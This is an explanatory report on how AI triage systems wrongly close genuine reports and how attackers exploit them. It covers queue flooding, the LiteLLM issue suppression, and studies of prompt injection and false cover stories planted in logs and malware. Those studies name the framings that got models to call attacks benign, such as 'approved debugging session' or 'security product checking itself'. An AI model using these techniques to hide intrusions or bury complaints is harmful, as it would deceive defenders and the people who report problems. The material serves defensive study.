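# Gaming AI triage systems to suppress legitimate reports and complaints

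## How automated report triage works and how a genuine report gets lost

Automated report triage uses software, increasingly language models, to sort incoming reports by validity, urgency and destination before anyone acts on them. Software companies use it for reports of security flaws, social media platforms for reports of abusive posts, and public bodies for complaints from the public. The operator is the organisation that runs the system and decides which reports it may close. Operators automate because reports arrive faster than staff can read them and many require no action.

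A triage system is meant to close reports, but it sometimes closes a genuine one, meaning a report that a competent reviewer with full information would act on. In some cases, a person has caused this deliberately. In others, researchers have played the attacker in a laboratory, which shows that a technique can work but not that anyone has used it in practice. A genuine report can also go unread with no attacker involved, which shows only that the system has a weak point.

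Most systems have some version of six stages: intake, a duplicate check, a judgement of validity and severity, routing to whoever can act, closure, and appeal. A fixed rule, a model or a person may handle each stage, and the mix differs a good deal between bug reports, abuse reports and consumer complaints.

### A bug report

HackerOne runs programmes through which outside researchers report security flaws to companies, often for a reward. Suppose a researcher finds that a web shop's order page leaks other customers' addresses. The researcher submits a written description with steps to reproduce the leak. In HackerOne's paid triage service, described in its *How Hai Triage Works*, an AI agent reviews the report, typically within 5 to 15 minutes. The agent may forward the report to the human validation team or leave it to a human intake analyst, who sees the agent's assessment alongside the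 text. If it has enough information and confidence, it may also act alone, either asking the researcher for more detail or closing the report as duplicate, informative, spam or not applicable. The AI can therefore close a report before any person has read it, though in HackerOne's *Agentic Signal Enrichment*, a separate product for customers' own teams, it only makes recommendations.

The duplicate check compares the new report with the programme's earlier ones. HackerOne's *Agentic Duplicate Detection* describes software that looks for candidates by keyword, meaning and technical details such as the affected web address, then compares the type of flaw, the target, the method of exploitation and the root cause. The software proposes an earlier report as the original, and a person can accept or override that choice. Two reports of the same type of flaw at different addresses do not count as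 duplicates, even if the root cause is the same. If a flaw reappears some time after its repair, the software flags it for investigation. If someone reported a similar leak on the shop's returns page last year, these distinctions determine whether the new report counts as a duplicate.

People judge validity and severity. A HackerOne analyst summarizes the steps to reproduce the problem and its likely impact, suggests a severity on a standard scoring scale, and sends the report to the shop's security team. That team can still change the severity and the outcome.

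The label a report receives when it is closed can affect the researcher's reputation. According to HackerOne's *Report States*, a resolved report adds 7 points, an informative one changes nothing, "not applicable" subtracts 5 points and spam subtracts 10. A report also closes automatically as informative, whatever its merits, if the researcher leaves a request for more information unanswered for over 30 days.

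People handle appeals. According to HackerOne's *Hacker Mediation*, the platform asks the customer to try to settle the dispute within three business days and may then step in itself. Researchers can request mediation only if their "signal", a measure of their track record, is above zero and the report was closed within the past three months. A "not applicable" label affects the signal, so a newcomer whose first report wrongly receives that label probably cannot contest it this way.

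### An abuse report

The path of an abuse report is harder to see from outside, but *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, a June 2026 case from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, reconstructs one in detail. An Instagram user posted an eight-second video of a woman adjusting her dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. The next day, Meta's automated system for finding harmful posts that are likely to spread flagged the video. A few days later, two users reported it for pornography. Neither the automated detection nor the reports ranked high enough for human review, and neither did an appeal by one of the users. The low ranking had the same effect as a decision that the video was acceptable, although nobody at Meta had made one.

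Humans assessed whether the video broke Meta's rules only after the user appealed to the Board and the Board took up the case. Meta's specialists then found that it broke none, but restricted it to adults. Their policy on intimate imagery required a sign that the woman had not consented: a vengeful caption or title, an independent source such as the police or the press, or a report from the woman herself or someone sharing her name. The user, a friend of hers, said the video was an AI-generated impersonation, but Meta does not rely on friends' reports at scale because it cannot verify that they speak for the person shown. The Board overruled Meta and held that AI-generated impersonation of this kind is non-consensual by default.

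The report failed both because it never got through the queue and because the written policy gave no weight to what the friend knew, so a faster queue alone would not have saved it. Nothing in the case points to an attacker. The case also shows how much the meaning of "genuine" can depend on the reviewer's standard, since Meta's own experts looked at the video and still disagreed with the Board.

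Timers have closed abuse reports too. In February 2023 a Facebook user reported a post showing a woman with serious physical injuries three times for inciting violence. The Oversight Board found that, under the rule then in force, a report closed automatically if nobody reviewed it within 48 hours. The post stayed up for nearly two years in all without a human moderator reviewing it, and Meta removed it after the Board selected the case.

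### A consumer complaint

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) takes complaints about banks, lenders and the credit bureaus that keep files on borrowers. A person with an error in their credit file fills in a form, which the CFPB screens for completeness, according to its *Your company's role in the complaint process*. Software then forwards many complaints automatically, while others need manual review. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) covers 6.6 million complaints from 2025. The CFPB sent 90% of them to companies, nearly all within a day, referred 3% to other regulators and found 7% "not actionable".

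The company named in the complaint then judges its merits. It has 15 days to respond, or 60 if it sends an interim reply, and it picks the closure category itself. Companies closed 53% of complaints with an explanation only and 37% with non-monetary relief. The Bureau monitors these responses, and its analyses suggest that the category generally fits the written reply.

Companies also check for duplicates. In 2025 they returned about 302,200 complaints as duplicates, which the CFPB leaves out of both its totals and its public database. They returned another 469,800 on suspicion of fraud, and the CFPB does not publish those either. One credit bureau accounted for more than 90% of the fraud returns, but the counts don't show why. The returns may reflect real abuse, since the CFPB describes credit repair firms that misuse the complaint process as a business tool, or the company may be too quick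 to use a convenient category.

According to the CFPB's *Learn how the complaint process works*, the consumer has 60 days to comment on the company's response. This lets the consumer object, but it is much weaker than an appeal that leads to a second decision.

### Wrongful closure and lost case

A wrongful closure occurs when a genuine report is closed or rejected. A lost case is a real problem with no report left for a human to review. One problem may produce several reports, so a wrongful closure does not necessarily lead to a lost case.

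Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, measured how often a language model closed genuine security alerts and how often an attack was lost as a result. These alerts are in effect reports written by software. Detectors notice something odd on a network, and the model decides whether an analyst should see it. In a simulated company network, Google's Gemini 4 closed 21 of the 59 alerts in which it could see evidence of an attack. Twelve of the 39 attacks that the detectors had found were left with no alert. Canale then tested a different design, in which evidence of one attack raised alerts on several linked accounts and machines, and fixed rules sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts. With this design, the same model closed 109 alerts that showed attack events but lost no attack, because each attack kept at least one other alert. The design lost four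 attacks in three new simulations, so the redundancy helps but does not guarantee that every attack keeps an alert.

A flaw that dozens of researchers have noticed can still be caught after several reports of it are wrongly closed. Complaints from people often lack this redundancy. A consumer may be the only person who knows about an error in their credit file, and then one wrongful closure loses the case.

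### Why wrongful closures stay out of sight

When a triage system passes on a false alarm, a reviewer loses a few minutes finding out that it is false. When the system closes a report, usually nobody sees it, even if it is genuine. *REFINE* (2026), a framework for triaging security alerts, builds on this asymmetry. A missed threat lets an intrusion continue undetected, whereas a false alarm the system fails to close only stays in the human queue.

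Reviewers give a verdict on every report the triage system forwards, so the operator can work out what share of those reports was genuine. The operator can't work out what share of all genuine reports was forwarded, because it has no verdicts on the ones the system closed. As a result, a system that closes too many reports will look efficient to the operator.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) could count the attacks among closed alerts because it used recorded network activity in which the attacks were already labelled. A language-model agent, organised in five common ways, was given 1,247 alerts, 225 of them attack-related. Even the best of the five versions missed 40.4% of the attack alerts, leaving about 91 among the more than a thousand alerts it closed, though nobody was trying to deceive it. The agents often closed an alert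 because a search returned nothing. They also ran roughly as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating one, although only dismissal ends the inquiry. The exact miss rate may not apply in other settings, since 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two detection rules about web-server errors.

A reporter who learns the outcome can object, which is the main safeguard that human reports have and machine alerts lack. HackerOne's researchers and the CFPB's complainants hear back, but social media users often don't. In *Cleaning Up the Streets*, Zhang, Montague and Jhaver (2023) interviewed 25 people who had recently flagged posts. A few were sure that platforms completely automate removal decisions, others pictured a team of moderators, and several had not been told of any decision. Some had started going back to the post to check whether it was still there.

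### Who may want a report suppressed, and what they control

The person or firm that a report concerns has the most obvious motive to suppress it, and usually controls part of the evidence. Whoever posts an abusive video writes its caption and decides whether to declare it AI-generated. Meta told the Oversight Board that it had not labelled the Instagram video partly because the poster had not declared it. A firm facing a consumer complaint controls more of the evidence. It writes the reply, chooses which documents to attach, and selects the category under which the complaint closes, but it does not control what the consumer wrote.

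An attacker hiding an intrusion wants the alerts about it closed. Much of an alert is text the attacker produced during the attack. Canale lists the path of the attacker's program, the command that started it, the justification typed into an access request, and the User-Agent, a line that a browser or other program sends to identify itself to a website. The attacker normally can't change the company's inventory of devices or the fixed rules on what the model may close.

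An intruder who controls such text can use prompt injection, which means placing text in material that a model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. Suppose a customer's letter about a broken kettle ends by asking any software that summarises it to write in rhyme. If the model writes a rhyming summary, it has followed a sentence that it should only have summarised. The intruder can instead supply a cover story, a plausible but false explanation that leads the model to classify a real problem as harmless.

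The operator may prefer fewer open reports, and it controls nearly everything, including the wording of the intake form, the priority thresholds, the timers, the labels, the right of appeal and what becomes public. In February 2026 the CFPB put new warning notices in front of its complaint form. The consumer group NCLC (2026) objected that people had to agree to "legally dubious" statements about their eligibility, even when complaining about a mortgage, and that the change appeared to follow industry requests. In June the CFPB announced that it would count only complaints waiting more than 30 days as backlog. No outsider could have taken either step, but neither proves an intent to suppress complaints. The Bureau's stated aims are to curb misuse and to use its staff well.

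### When the complaint is a public post

Some complaints never enter a queue because they are public posts, such as a customer's warning about a shop or an account of harassment. Someone who wants such a post removed files reports against it. Zhang and colleagues interviewed someone whose friends and colleagues had their accounts suspended after hostile users all reported them for spam or some other invented offence. The researchers also cite a case in which fans of Chinese celebrities openly coordinated reports against posts critical of their idols.

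An adversary who wants a public complaint removed needs the triage system to accept a false claim, which is the opposite of the error that buries a true report in the queue. Defences against one error can therefore make the other more likely. Meta told the Oversight Board that it discounted third-party reports because false claims could lead to the removal of images that consenting adults had chosen to share. The same caution meant that the friend's report about the Instagram video carried no weight.

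## Flooding the queue

Someone can suppress a genuine report without tampering with it by flooding the queue, which means sending so many false reports that reviewers delay the genuine one, filter it out or never read it. This works because a false report takes seconds to generate but minutes to check, and the operator has a fixed number of reviewers. Even a false report that convinces no one takes up some of their time.

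### How a flood moves the loss into the filter

Suppose an operator's reviewers can read 100 reports a day and receive 50, of which 10 are genuine. They can read them all. Then someone starts adding 450 false reports a day, and the reviewers can read only 100 of the 500. If they pick at random, each report has a one-in-five chance of being read, so on average they see 2 of the 10 genuine reports.

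Reading reports in order of arrival is no better. The queue grows by 400 reports a day, so after ten days a new report has about 4,000 others ahead of it and waits about 40 days. If a timer closes unread reports, as Facebook's 48-hour rule did, a long wait has the same effect as rejection.

The obvious response is to filter the reports. Suppose the filter removes 95% of the junk and, by mistake, 10% of the genuine reports. Of the 490 junk reports that now arrive each day (the usual 40 plus 450 from the flood), about 25 get through, along with 9 of the 10 genuine ones. Reviewers can easily read all 34, but they never see the genuine report that the filter removed.

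| Situation | Reports arriving per day | Reports read | Genuine reports seen, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flood, no filter | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| Flood, no filter | 500 | 100 | about 2 |
| Flood, with filter | 500 | about 34 | 9 |
| Flood over, filter still on | 50 | 11 | 9 |

The filter is clearly worth having during the flood. It also makes the attack harder by raising the number of false reports needed to use up the reviewers' spare time from 50 a day to nearly 1,800.

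However, because of the flood, genuine reports are now lost in the filter, where staff seldom look, rather than in the queue, where they can at least see a backlog. When the flood stops, the filter still discards one genuine report in ten, even though the reviewers could again read everything. An operator that judges the filter by the length of the queue has no reason to turn it off.

With a filter, the loss of genuine reports is also no longer random. When reviewers pick at random, every genuine report has the same chance of being read, and a reporter who tries again gets another chance. A filter tends to repeat its mistakes, so if it penalises clumsy English or accounts with no history, the same person may be rejected every time.

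The example assumes that the filter's error rates stay the same. A flooder who can see which reports get through will write junk that resembles them. The operator must then either let more junk in or tighten the filter and lose more genuine reports. Language models make such junk easy to produce, since they can give every false report its own wording and plausible details.

### Volume without an attacker

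Most of the extra submissions that operators receive are not meant to suppress anything. The best-known example among software projects is curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data over the internet. Since 2019, curl had paid rewards, known as bug bounties, to people who reported security flaws. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ended the rewards on January 31, 2026. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) describes this as an attempt to reduce "terror reporting". That remedy makes sense only if many of the people sending bad reports wanted the money, because someone trying to bury another person's report wouldn't care whether curl paid.

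Stenberg also moved curl's security reports from HackerOne to the code-hosting site GitHub. He reversed the move about a month later, calling it a mistake in *curl security moves again* (2026).

AI-assisted reports can also be useful. According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg can count over a hundred useful ones, and curl's developers fixed real faults because of them. The same tools that produce worthless reports help people find and describe real flaws, so both kinds of report increase together.

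Public bodies also receive a mix of complaints. The CFPB counted 6.6 million for 2025, or about 18,000 a day. Some came from credit repair firms that the Bureau accuses of misusing the process. These firms want entries removed from their clients' credit files and gain nothing if other people's complaints go unread, but their complaints take up staff time just as a deliberate flood would.

In the United Kingdom, a service called Objector uses AI to help people oppose planning applications near their homes. It scans an application for possible grounds for objection, ranks them by likely impact, and writes letters and speeches, according to press reports recounted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026). Two Kent residents designed it after spending, by their estimate, hundreds of hours fighting a plan for a building near their home. Experts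 have warned that such tools could bring the planning system to a halt. But Objector's users presumably do oppose the plans, and many might have given up without it.

A flood of genuine reports is harder to handle than a flood of junk. If all 450 extra reports in the example were genuine, there would be 460 genuine reports for reviewers who can read only 100 a day. Even a perfect filter would leave more than they could read. The operator would have to hire more reviewers or find a way to handle similar reports together.

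### The LiteLLM malware report

A deliberate case occurred on March 24, 2026. That morning, an attacker uploaded two versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public index from which developers install Python packages. LiteLLM is a library that lets programs use AI models from many providers, and the attacker's versions stole passwords and access keys from the machines they ran on. Investigators attribute the attack to a group called TeamPCP.

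The company FutureSearch found the malware by luck. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) explains that a bug made the malicious code launch copies of itself until an employee's machine crashed. At 11:48 UTC, a FutureSearch researcher posted a warning on LiteLLM's public issue page on GitHub, where users report problems to the developers.

Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports, based on GitHub's records, that a LiteLLM maintainer's account closed the issue without comment at 12:49 and began making 70 of the company's private code repositories public nine minutes later. This is strong evidence that the attacker controlled the account. FutureSearch noted that the issue now had the label "not planned", which developers normally use for requests they have decided not to act on.

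A flood of comments buried the warning as well. Boost Security counted 334 comments on the issue, and 293 of them were generic thanks in one of eight wordings. They came from 123 accounts, most of which looked like they belonged to real developers, with code, names and professional biographies. Boost Security infers that the attackers had stolen these developers' login sessions. Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON* dates the start of the flood to about 12:44, so it may have begun slightly before the closure.

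TeamPCP had apparently used the same method four days earlier. After an attack on Trivy, a security scanner, 96 accounts posted generic praise within about 30 seconds in a discussion of the incident, according to the timeline in *Trivy Supply Chain Compromise* (2026). Boost Security found that 89 of a sample of 95 accounts from the Trivy discussion also appeared in the LiteLLM flood. The security firm StepSecurity reports that an older Trivy discussion, in which users were warning each other about the new malware, disappeared.

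The warning survived the closure and flooding of the GitHub issue because people had also sent it elsewhere. FutureSearch had written directly to PyPI and the maintainers. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), 13 users also reported the package through a malware button on PyPI's site, a channel the attacker could not close or flood from GitHub. PyPI quarantined the package, which stopped further downloads. On GitHub, someone opened a clean issue at 13:48, an hour after the first one was closed.

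It is harder to establish whether the suppression caused additional harm. PyPI puts the time from upload to quarantine at 2 hours and 32 minutes. The first malicious version appeared at 10:39, so the quarantine came at about 13:11. On that timeline, the attacker would have silenced the public warning while people could still install the malware. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) instead says the packages were live for about 40 minutes, which would mean PyPI had removed them before FutureSearch posted its warning. PyPI's figure deserves more weight because PyPI carried out the quarantine and timed each step. LiteLLM itself also warns that anyone who installed the package as late as 16:00 may be affected.

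If PyPI is right, even a brief delay mattered, because users downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times, or about 780 times a minute while they were available. Some of those users might have waited if they had seen the warning, but nobody has shown how many.

LiteLLM is therefore a well-documented case of deliberate suppression, but nothing suggests AI triage was involved. The attacker closed the issue with a stolen account, which would have worked however the project sorted its reports, and aimed the flood at people reading a public page. A language model asked whether the problem was solved might also have been misled, since nearly nine in ten comments thanked someone for a solution, but nobody has reported that this happened. Software that hid repeated comments would have removed nearly all of the flood.

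### Comments to the South Coast air regulator

The second case involves more messages but weaker evidence of suppression. The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted 7–5 against rules that would have charged fees on new gas heaters and encouraged a switch to electric ones. Before the vote, the agency received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules, compared with the fewer than ten it normally receives on an agenda item.

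Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired the company CiviClick to produce the comments. According to a Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by GovTech as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, CiviClick's chief executive said the company had contacted more than half a million people in the region. Klink has taken credit for the campaign and says it let residents easily voice real concerns.

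Agency staff doubted that all the comments were real. Several messages in different people's names came from the same CiviClick email address, and one thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own staff had written. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Of the five who replied, two confirmed sending their comments and three said they knew nothing about them.

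Three unauthorised comments show that something went wrong, but five replies are far too few to estimate how much of the campaign was fake. People who had never heard of the rules may have ignored the agency's email or been especially likely to answer it. The agency called the result inconclusive, and no formal investigation had begun by March 2026.

The role of AI is just as uncertain. CiviClick advertises itself as an AI-powered platform, and the republished headline calls the comments AI-generated, but the article itself says it is unclear how the campaign used AI. CiviClick's chief executive has since told Takemura that the company did not use AI tools in this campaign, although it offers them to clients. An adviser to the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, does not believe him.

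Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the comments almost certainly influenced the vote. But the board also faced other pressures. Klink says almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. A federal prosecutor had threatened a legal challenge, and many residents who attended the meeting were worried about the cost.

This campaign's purpose was to make opposition look widespread. Unlike the LiteLLM flood, it does not appear to have been meant to stop anyone from reading a particular report, and neither account describes a genuine comment that went unread because of it. The main danger to genuine comments is how the agency reacts. At least two of the 20,000 messages came from people who meant them, and the agency would silence those people if it threw out the whole batch.

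### What entry requirements cost a first-time reporter

Operators can try to stop a flood by making reports harder to submit, but this also burdens genuine reporters. The burden is usually greatest for first-time reporters, who have no track record and little experience of the process.

**Confirming the sender.** When the South Coast agency contacted 172 people to confirm that they had sent their comments, only 5 replied. If it had rejected every comment whose author did not reply, it would have rejected 167, with no way to tell how many were genuine. The agency is now considering a secure portal that would check senders when they submit comments. People are more likely to complete a check when they are already filling in a form, but some will abandon the form instead.

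**Rate limits and account age.** A limit on reports per account works well against one person with one account. It would have been much less effective against the LiteLLM flood, in which the busiest account posted only seven comments. Even limited to one comment each, the 123 accounts could have posted three times as many comments as everyone else on the page. A minimum account age would have been even less effective. Boost Security found that 93 of the 123 accounts were at least two years old, so a two-year minimum would have let in about three-quarters of the flooders while excluding every genuine newcomer.

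Many security teams ask for a proof of concept, which is a working demonstration of the flaw. This is a good test for software bugs because a reviewer or a machine can run the demonstration and see whether it works, however persuasive the text around it. But it excludes people who have noticed a real problem and can't explain it. The first sign of the LiteLLM malware was a crashed computer. An engineer could trace the cause, but a less experienced user might have had only the crash to report. The requirement makes even less sense for abuse or consumer complaints, where someone else often has the evidence.

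**Fees and deposits.** A fee costs flooders more than anyone else because they pay it many times. At $5 a report, the 450 false reports in the example would cost $2,250 a day. That would stop most people who send junk in the hope of a reward, but perhaps not a company with a lot to lose from a complaint. A genuine reporter pays only once, but often has nothing to gain from reporting. If two of the ten genuine reporters gave up rather than pay, the fee would lose twice as many genuine reports as the filter did. A refundable deposit is easier on genuine reporters, but they have to trust the operator to judge their reports fairly.

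Ending a bounty, as curl did, adds no new hurdle for reporters. But it removes the reason some skilled people had to look for vulnerabilities, and it has no effect on a flooder who never wanted the money.

California has also tried to deter the people who organise fake campaigns. A law signed in July 2026 prohibits organisations that employ lobbyists from creating a false impression of public support or opposition, according to a summary by the California Assembly (2026). It also bars them from writing to state officials under a fake identity or using someone's name without permission. The law adds no burden for genuine commenters, but it helps only if investigators can identify who was behind a campaign, and it may not cover messages to a regional agency like the one in Los Angeles.

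### Rejecting text that looks AI-written

The most tempting shortcut is to reject all submissions that appear to be written by a language model. The California Legislature took a step in this direction with another bill, *SB 1159* (2026), which the governor approved on September 30. The version that an Assembly committee considered in June stated that AI systems are not "persons" with a right to comment or request records. It also allowed agencies to use AI detection tools on what they receive.

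Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, objected that the bill would hinder participation and do little about fraud. The South Coast case supports their point about fraud. The three people who denied writing to the agency would have had the same complaint about the use of their names if a human had written every word. A detector of AI-written text would miss a forged letter typed by hand but flag an honest one drafted with a chatbot. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that such drafting help may be especially valuable to people with disabilities. It proposed amendments to protect people who use AI for their own comments and to make it unlawful to pretend that a real person had taken part.

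The bill also relied on detection tools that an earlier California law requires large AI providers to offer. As the committee describes that law, the tools identify audio, images and video made by the provider's own systems. This is a practical problem because most public comments are text.

Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would be a poor filter for reports, because the use of AI doesn't show whether the reported problem is real. Such a filter would reject all of the hundred or more good AI-assisted reports that Stenberg has seen. It might also have rejected the first public warning about malware in LiteLLM, since the FutureSearch engineer who noticed the problem used Claude Code, an AI coding tool, to help find the cause.

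Penalties give reporters more to lose if they misjudge a report. In its published policy, quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, curl threatens to ban and publicly ridicule people who waste the team's time with worthless reports. The policy is aimed at bad reports rather than AI use, and an experienced researcher can probably tell whether a report is worthless. But a first-time reporter who has used a chatbot to write up something odd, and isn't sure it matters, may decide not to submit it. The operator can't count that as a wrongful closure, because the report never enters the queue.

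Well-documented cases of a genuine report being rejected because it looked AI-written are hard to find, but this is weak evidence that such rejections are rare. For a case to become public, the operator would have to give suspected AI use as its reason, and the reporter would then have to prove elsewhere that the problem was real. A first-time reporter who receives a one-line rejection is unlikely to pursue it that far.

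## Text that leads the model to dismiss a genuine report

An attacker can also try to change how the model judges one particular report, without manipulating the queue. Someone else wrote that report and the attacker usually can't edit it, so the attacker has to control something else that the model reads at the same time.

The accused party often supplies some of the text that a triage model reads, such as a post's caption, a company's reply to a complaint or the file names in a security alert. Anyone with an account can usually comment under a public bug report, and a model that summarises the discussion will read those comments. Outsiders have far less opportunity to influence how a model reads a private bug report, because normally only the reporter and the software company can add to it.

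### Instructions and cover stories

Suppose a tenant complains to a housing authority that the heating has been off for three weeks, and a model reads the complaint together with the landlord's reply. The landlord could use prompt injection, hiding a line in the reply that orders any software reading it to close the case. Or the landlord could use a cover story, falsely claiming that an engineer repaired the boiler on Tuesday and that the tenant has confirmed it works. The cover story contains no instructions, but a model that accepts it as true will close the complaint for what looks like a good reason.

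A model can refuse the landlord's hidden instruction without knowing anything about the boiler, because a landlord has no authority over the triage. To reject the false claim that an engineer repaired the boiler, it has to find out whether the engineer came. A reviewer who later finds the hidden instruction knows that someone tampered with the process, but the false claim looks like any other reply, and the landlord can call it a misunderstanding.

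In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested several kinds of text that an attacker might plant in security logs. They generated artificial log entries, 120 of them malicious in each test, and added the text to one field that an attacker could write to. They asked GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, to classify each entry. Blunt orders to disregard earlier instructions never worked. Fake notes from a security administrator led the model to label 68% of the malicious entries benign. That fell to 15% when the prompt marked each field and warned that its contents were untrusted. These notes are part instruction and part cover story, because they contain an order but rely on a false claim about who is giving it.

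Summaries were easier to corrupt than labels. When the planted text imitated the end of the log followed by a finished verdict, 96% of the summaries left out the attack, played it down or accepted the false verdict. None of them explicitly labeled the entry benign, so software that checked only for such labels would have missed the corruption. Restricting the model to prewritten sentences lowered the rate to 38%. This is a problem for operators who have a person make the final decision after reading the model's summary.

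Planted instructions succeeded much more often in another experiment, *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026), averaging 83.4% against three production models with no special defences. Splitting the text across several log entries, to evade filters that check one entry at a time, still succeeded 76.4% of the time. A combination of input filtering, a hardened prompt and output checks cut successful attacks by 90.4%, leaving a residual vulnerability of 8.4%. Hiding an attacker's activity was only one of four goals in these tests, along with raising false alarms, leaking information and taking over the output, so the average doesn't show how often a model would dismiss a real attack. But it is a good reason not to assume that models now ignore all planted instructions.

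### What the model closes without a cover story

The damage a cover story does can only be measured against the number of genuine reports the model would close without one. Canale measured both in the same simulated company, which has 200 employees, 343 devices and about 415,000 logged events a day. The simulator is modelled on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure. It adds 26 types of attack and much harmless activity that resembles them, such as nightly backups and engineers using emergency access during a real outage. The simulator labels every event, so Canale could follow each attack from the first log entry to the model's decision.

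Detectors combine weak signals into alerts. For each alert, the model receives up to 25 of the events behind it and background such as the employee's job and whether they are on call. It labels the alert "malicious", "benign" or "needs review" and gives a confidence score. A "benign" label with a score of at least 0.7 closes the alert.

Canale counts lost cases as well as closed alerts. In the main test, the detectors found 39 of 73 attacks. Gemini 4 then lost 12 of the 39, and Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a cheaper Google model, lost 17. The models also cut false alarms from about 33 a day to about 3, so an operator might want them despite the losses.

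The simulator planted instructions in 10% of the fields that an attacker could write to, but these probably made little difference. In a separate test where the share was 50%, neither model closed any case because of them.

A closing policy helped somewhat. It let the model close an alert only if the model's confidence was at least 0.9 and the detectors' risk score was below 0.9. Flash-lite's wrongful closures fell from 31 alerts to 17, but its lost cases fell only from 17 to 11. Analysts also had to handle 4.6 more false alarms a day.

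The models made these mistakes by finding the right events and classifying them as harmless. Neither model cited an event that was missing from the alert, and when the alert concerned a real attack, more than half of the events they cited were part of that attack. A cover story is meant to make this kind of mistake more common.

### Fixed instructions and an attacker who retries

Canale first tested fixed instructions, such as orders to classify the activity as benign. The simulator ran each attack with and without the added text to isolate its effect. With instructions in every field the attacker could write, flash-lite closed one case that it otherwise kept open, and kept open three that it otherwise closed. The instructions didn't lead Gemini 4 to close any cases, and made it more likely to call a case malicious. Since roughly 10% of verdicts flipped anyway, flash-lite's one closure may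 have been due to chance.

Canale also used flash-lite as the next attacker, which could revise its text after each attempt but saw only the triage model's verdict. It wrote text for fields that a real intruder would control, such as a program's name or the reason given for requesting access. It had up to eight attempts against flash-lite and four against Gemini 4, where Canale's budget also limited the number of cases. The percentages below cover only the cases that the triage model had kept open before the attacker added anything.

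| | Flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases examined | 46 | 28 |
| Closed with no added text | 19 | 4 |
| Cases the attacker then tried to close | 27 | 24 |
| Closed at the first attempt | 22% | 17% |
| Closed within four attempts | 37% | 17% |
| Closed within eight attempts | 56% | not tested |
| Closed within four attempts, with closing policy | 22% | 8% |
| Closed within eight attempts, with closing policy | 30% | not tested |

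The texts that worked described the intrusion as an approved debugging session, an automated health check or routine maintenance with a ticket number. The closing policy stopped some of them, but a convincing cover story can raise the model's confidence above the threshold. The risk score is a better safeguard because it comes from the detectors, and the model can't change it.

Persistence worked against flash-lite, which ended up closing about 34 of the 46 cases, including the 19 it had closed unprompted. Gemini 4 was much harder to mislead, and its percentages represent very few cases, with four closures out of 24 without the policy and two with it.

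A real intruder may never learn the verdict, which would make retrying less useful, but all of the successes against Gemini 4 came at the first attempt, before the attacker had any feedback. An attacker can also practise on a different model. Canale replayed the stories against a small model that was trained for this triage task and that the attacker had never seen. The small model closed 5 of the 34 cases with no added text and 11 when the attacker could choose the best of the existing stories.

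Failed attempts are risky for the attacker. Each model classified the case as malicious in more than 80% of the attempts against it. An operator that logs rejected explanations could treat several from the same account as a warning.

### Limiting what a believed story can close

In Canale's second design, one attack raises several alerts and the riskiest go straight to analysts, which limits the damage from a single wrong verdict. In three simulations, its detectors found 127 attacks, and 102 of them reached analysts regardless of Gemini 4's verdict. The other 25 depended on that verdict, and it lost none of them. Given the same alerts but no closing policy, it would have lost four.

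Only 8 of the 25 attacks had an alert containing text that an intruder could write. Gemini 4 closed one of those eight on its own when Canale scored it again. For each of the other seven, the attacker wrote a cover story into every field it controlled and had four rounds to improve it. The defenders still missed none of the seven attacks. The attacker twice got the model to close the targeted alert, but each time another alert about the same attack remained, and the attacker couldn't write to any of its fields.

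Seven cases are too few to show that the system is safe. If a cover story worked in a third of such attacks, an attacker would still fail seven times in a row about 6% of the time. Even without this attacker, the system's clean record didn't hold in three new simulations, which Canale generated after settling the design. Gemini 4 lost 4 of the 23 attacks that depended on it in those simulations, and 4 of 48 across all six. Canale points out that Gemini 4 can answer the same question differently on different runs, so a clean record on one set of cases doesn't guarantee a clean record on another.

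The simulation also favors the defenders. Every system keeps complete logs, and the records linking people to their devices have no gaps. The surviving alerts depend on those links, so fewer alerts would probably survive at a company with patchy records. The attacker was a small model on a small budget, and a person who knew the company might write better stories. The results come from one researcher's simulator, but they and the code are public, so others can check them.

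### Malware that explains itself

*ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested cover stories on real malicious programs. Many security teams receive more suspicious files than they can examine, and some use a model to decide which deserve attention. The model reads a structured summary of each file, which includes text from the file itself. Whoever made the file can therefore put a cover story in that text without changing what the program does.

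Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 35 of 50 unmodified malicious Windows programs to be malicious. Choi and colleagues then added text to each program that falsely described it as part of a legitimate security product. This changed 30 of the 35 verdicts to benign. Explicit instructions to the model, placed in the same files, changed none of the verdicts. The researchers made one attempt per file and did not adapt the false description to the model's answers.

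The story worked best when it explained the features that looked suspicious. In a comparison using simpler versions of the text, a vague claim that the file was an academic sample changed 40% of verdicts to benign, a claim that it was part of an authorised security test changed 51%, and a claim that it was a security product checking itself changed 83%. Real security products watch the keyboard, inspect other programs and restart with the computer, so the last story offered an innocent explanation for each of those behaviours. When Choi and colleagues adapted that story to 40 malicious Linux programs, Gemini called only 16 benign. Many of these programs resembled software for hijacking household devices, behaviour that a security product explained less convincingly.

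A story can also backfire. In small pilot tests, contradictory details led the model to conclude that the file was disguised, and it treated repeated legal boilerplate as padding. Defenders can use such contradictions as evidence, but this catches only careless attackers.

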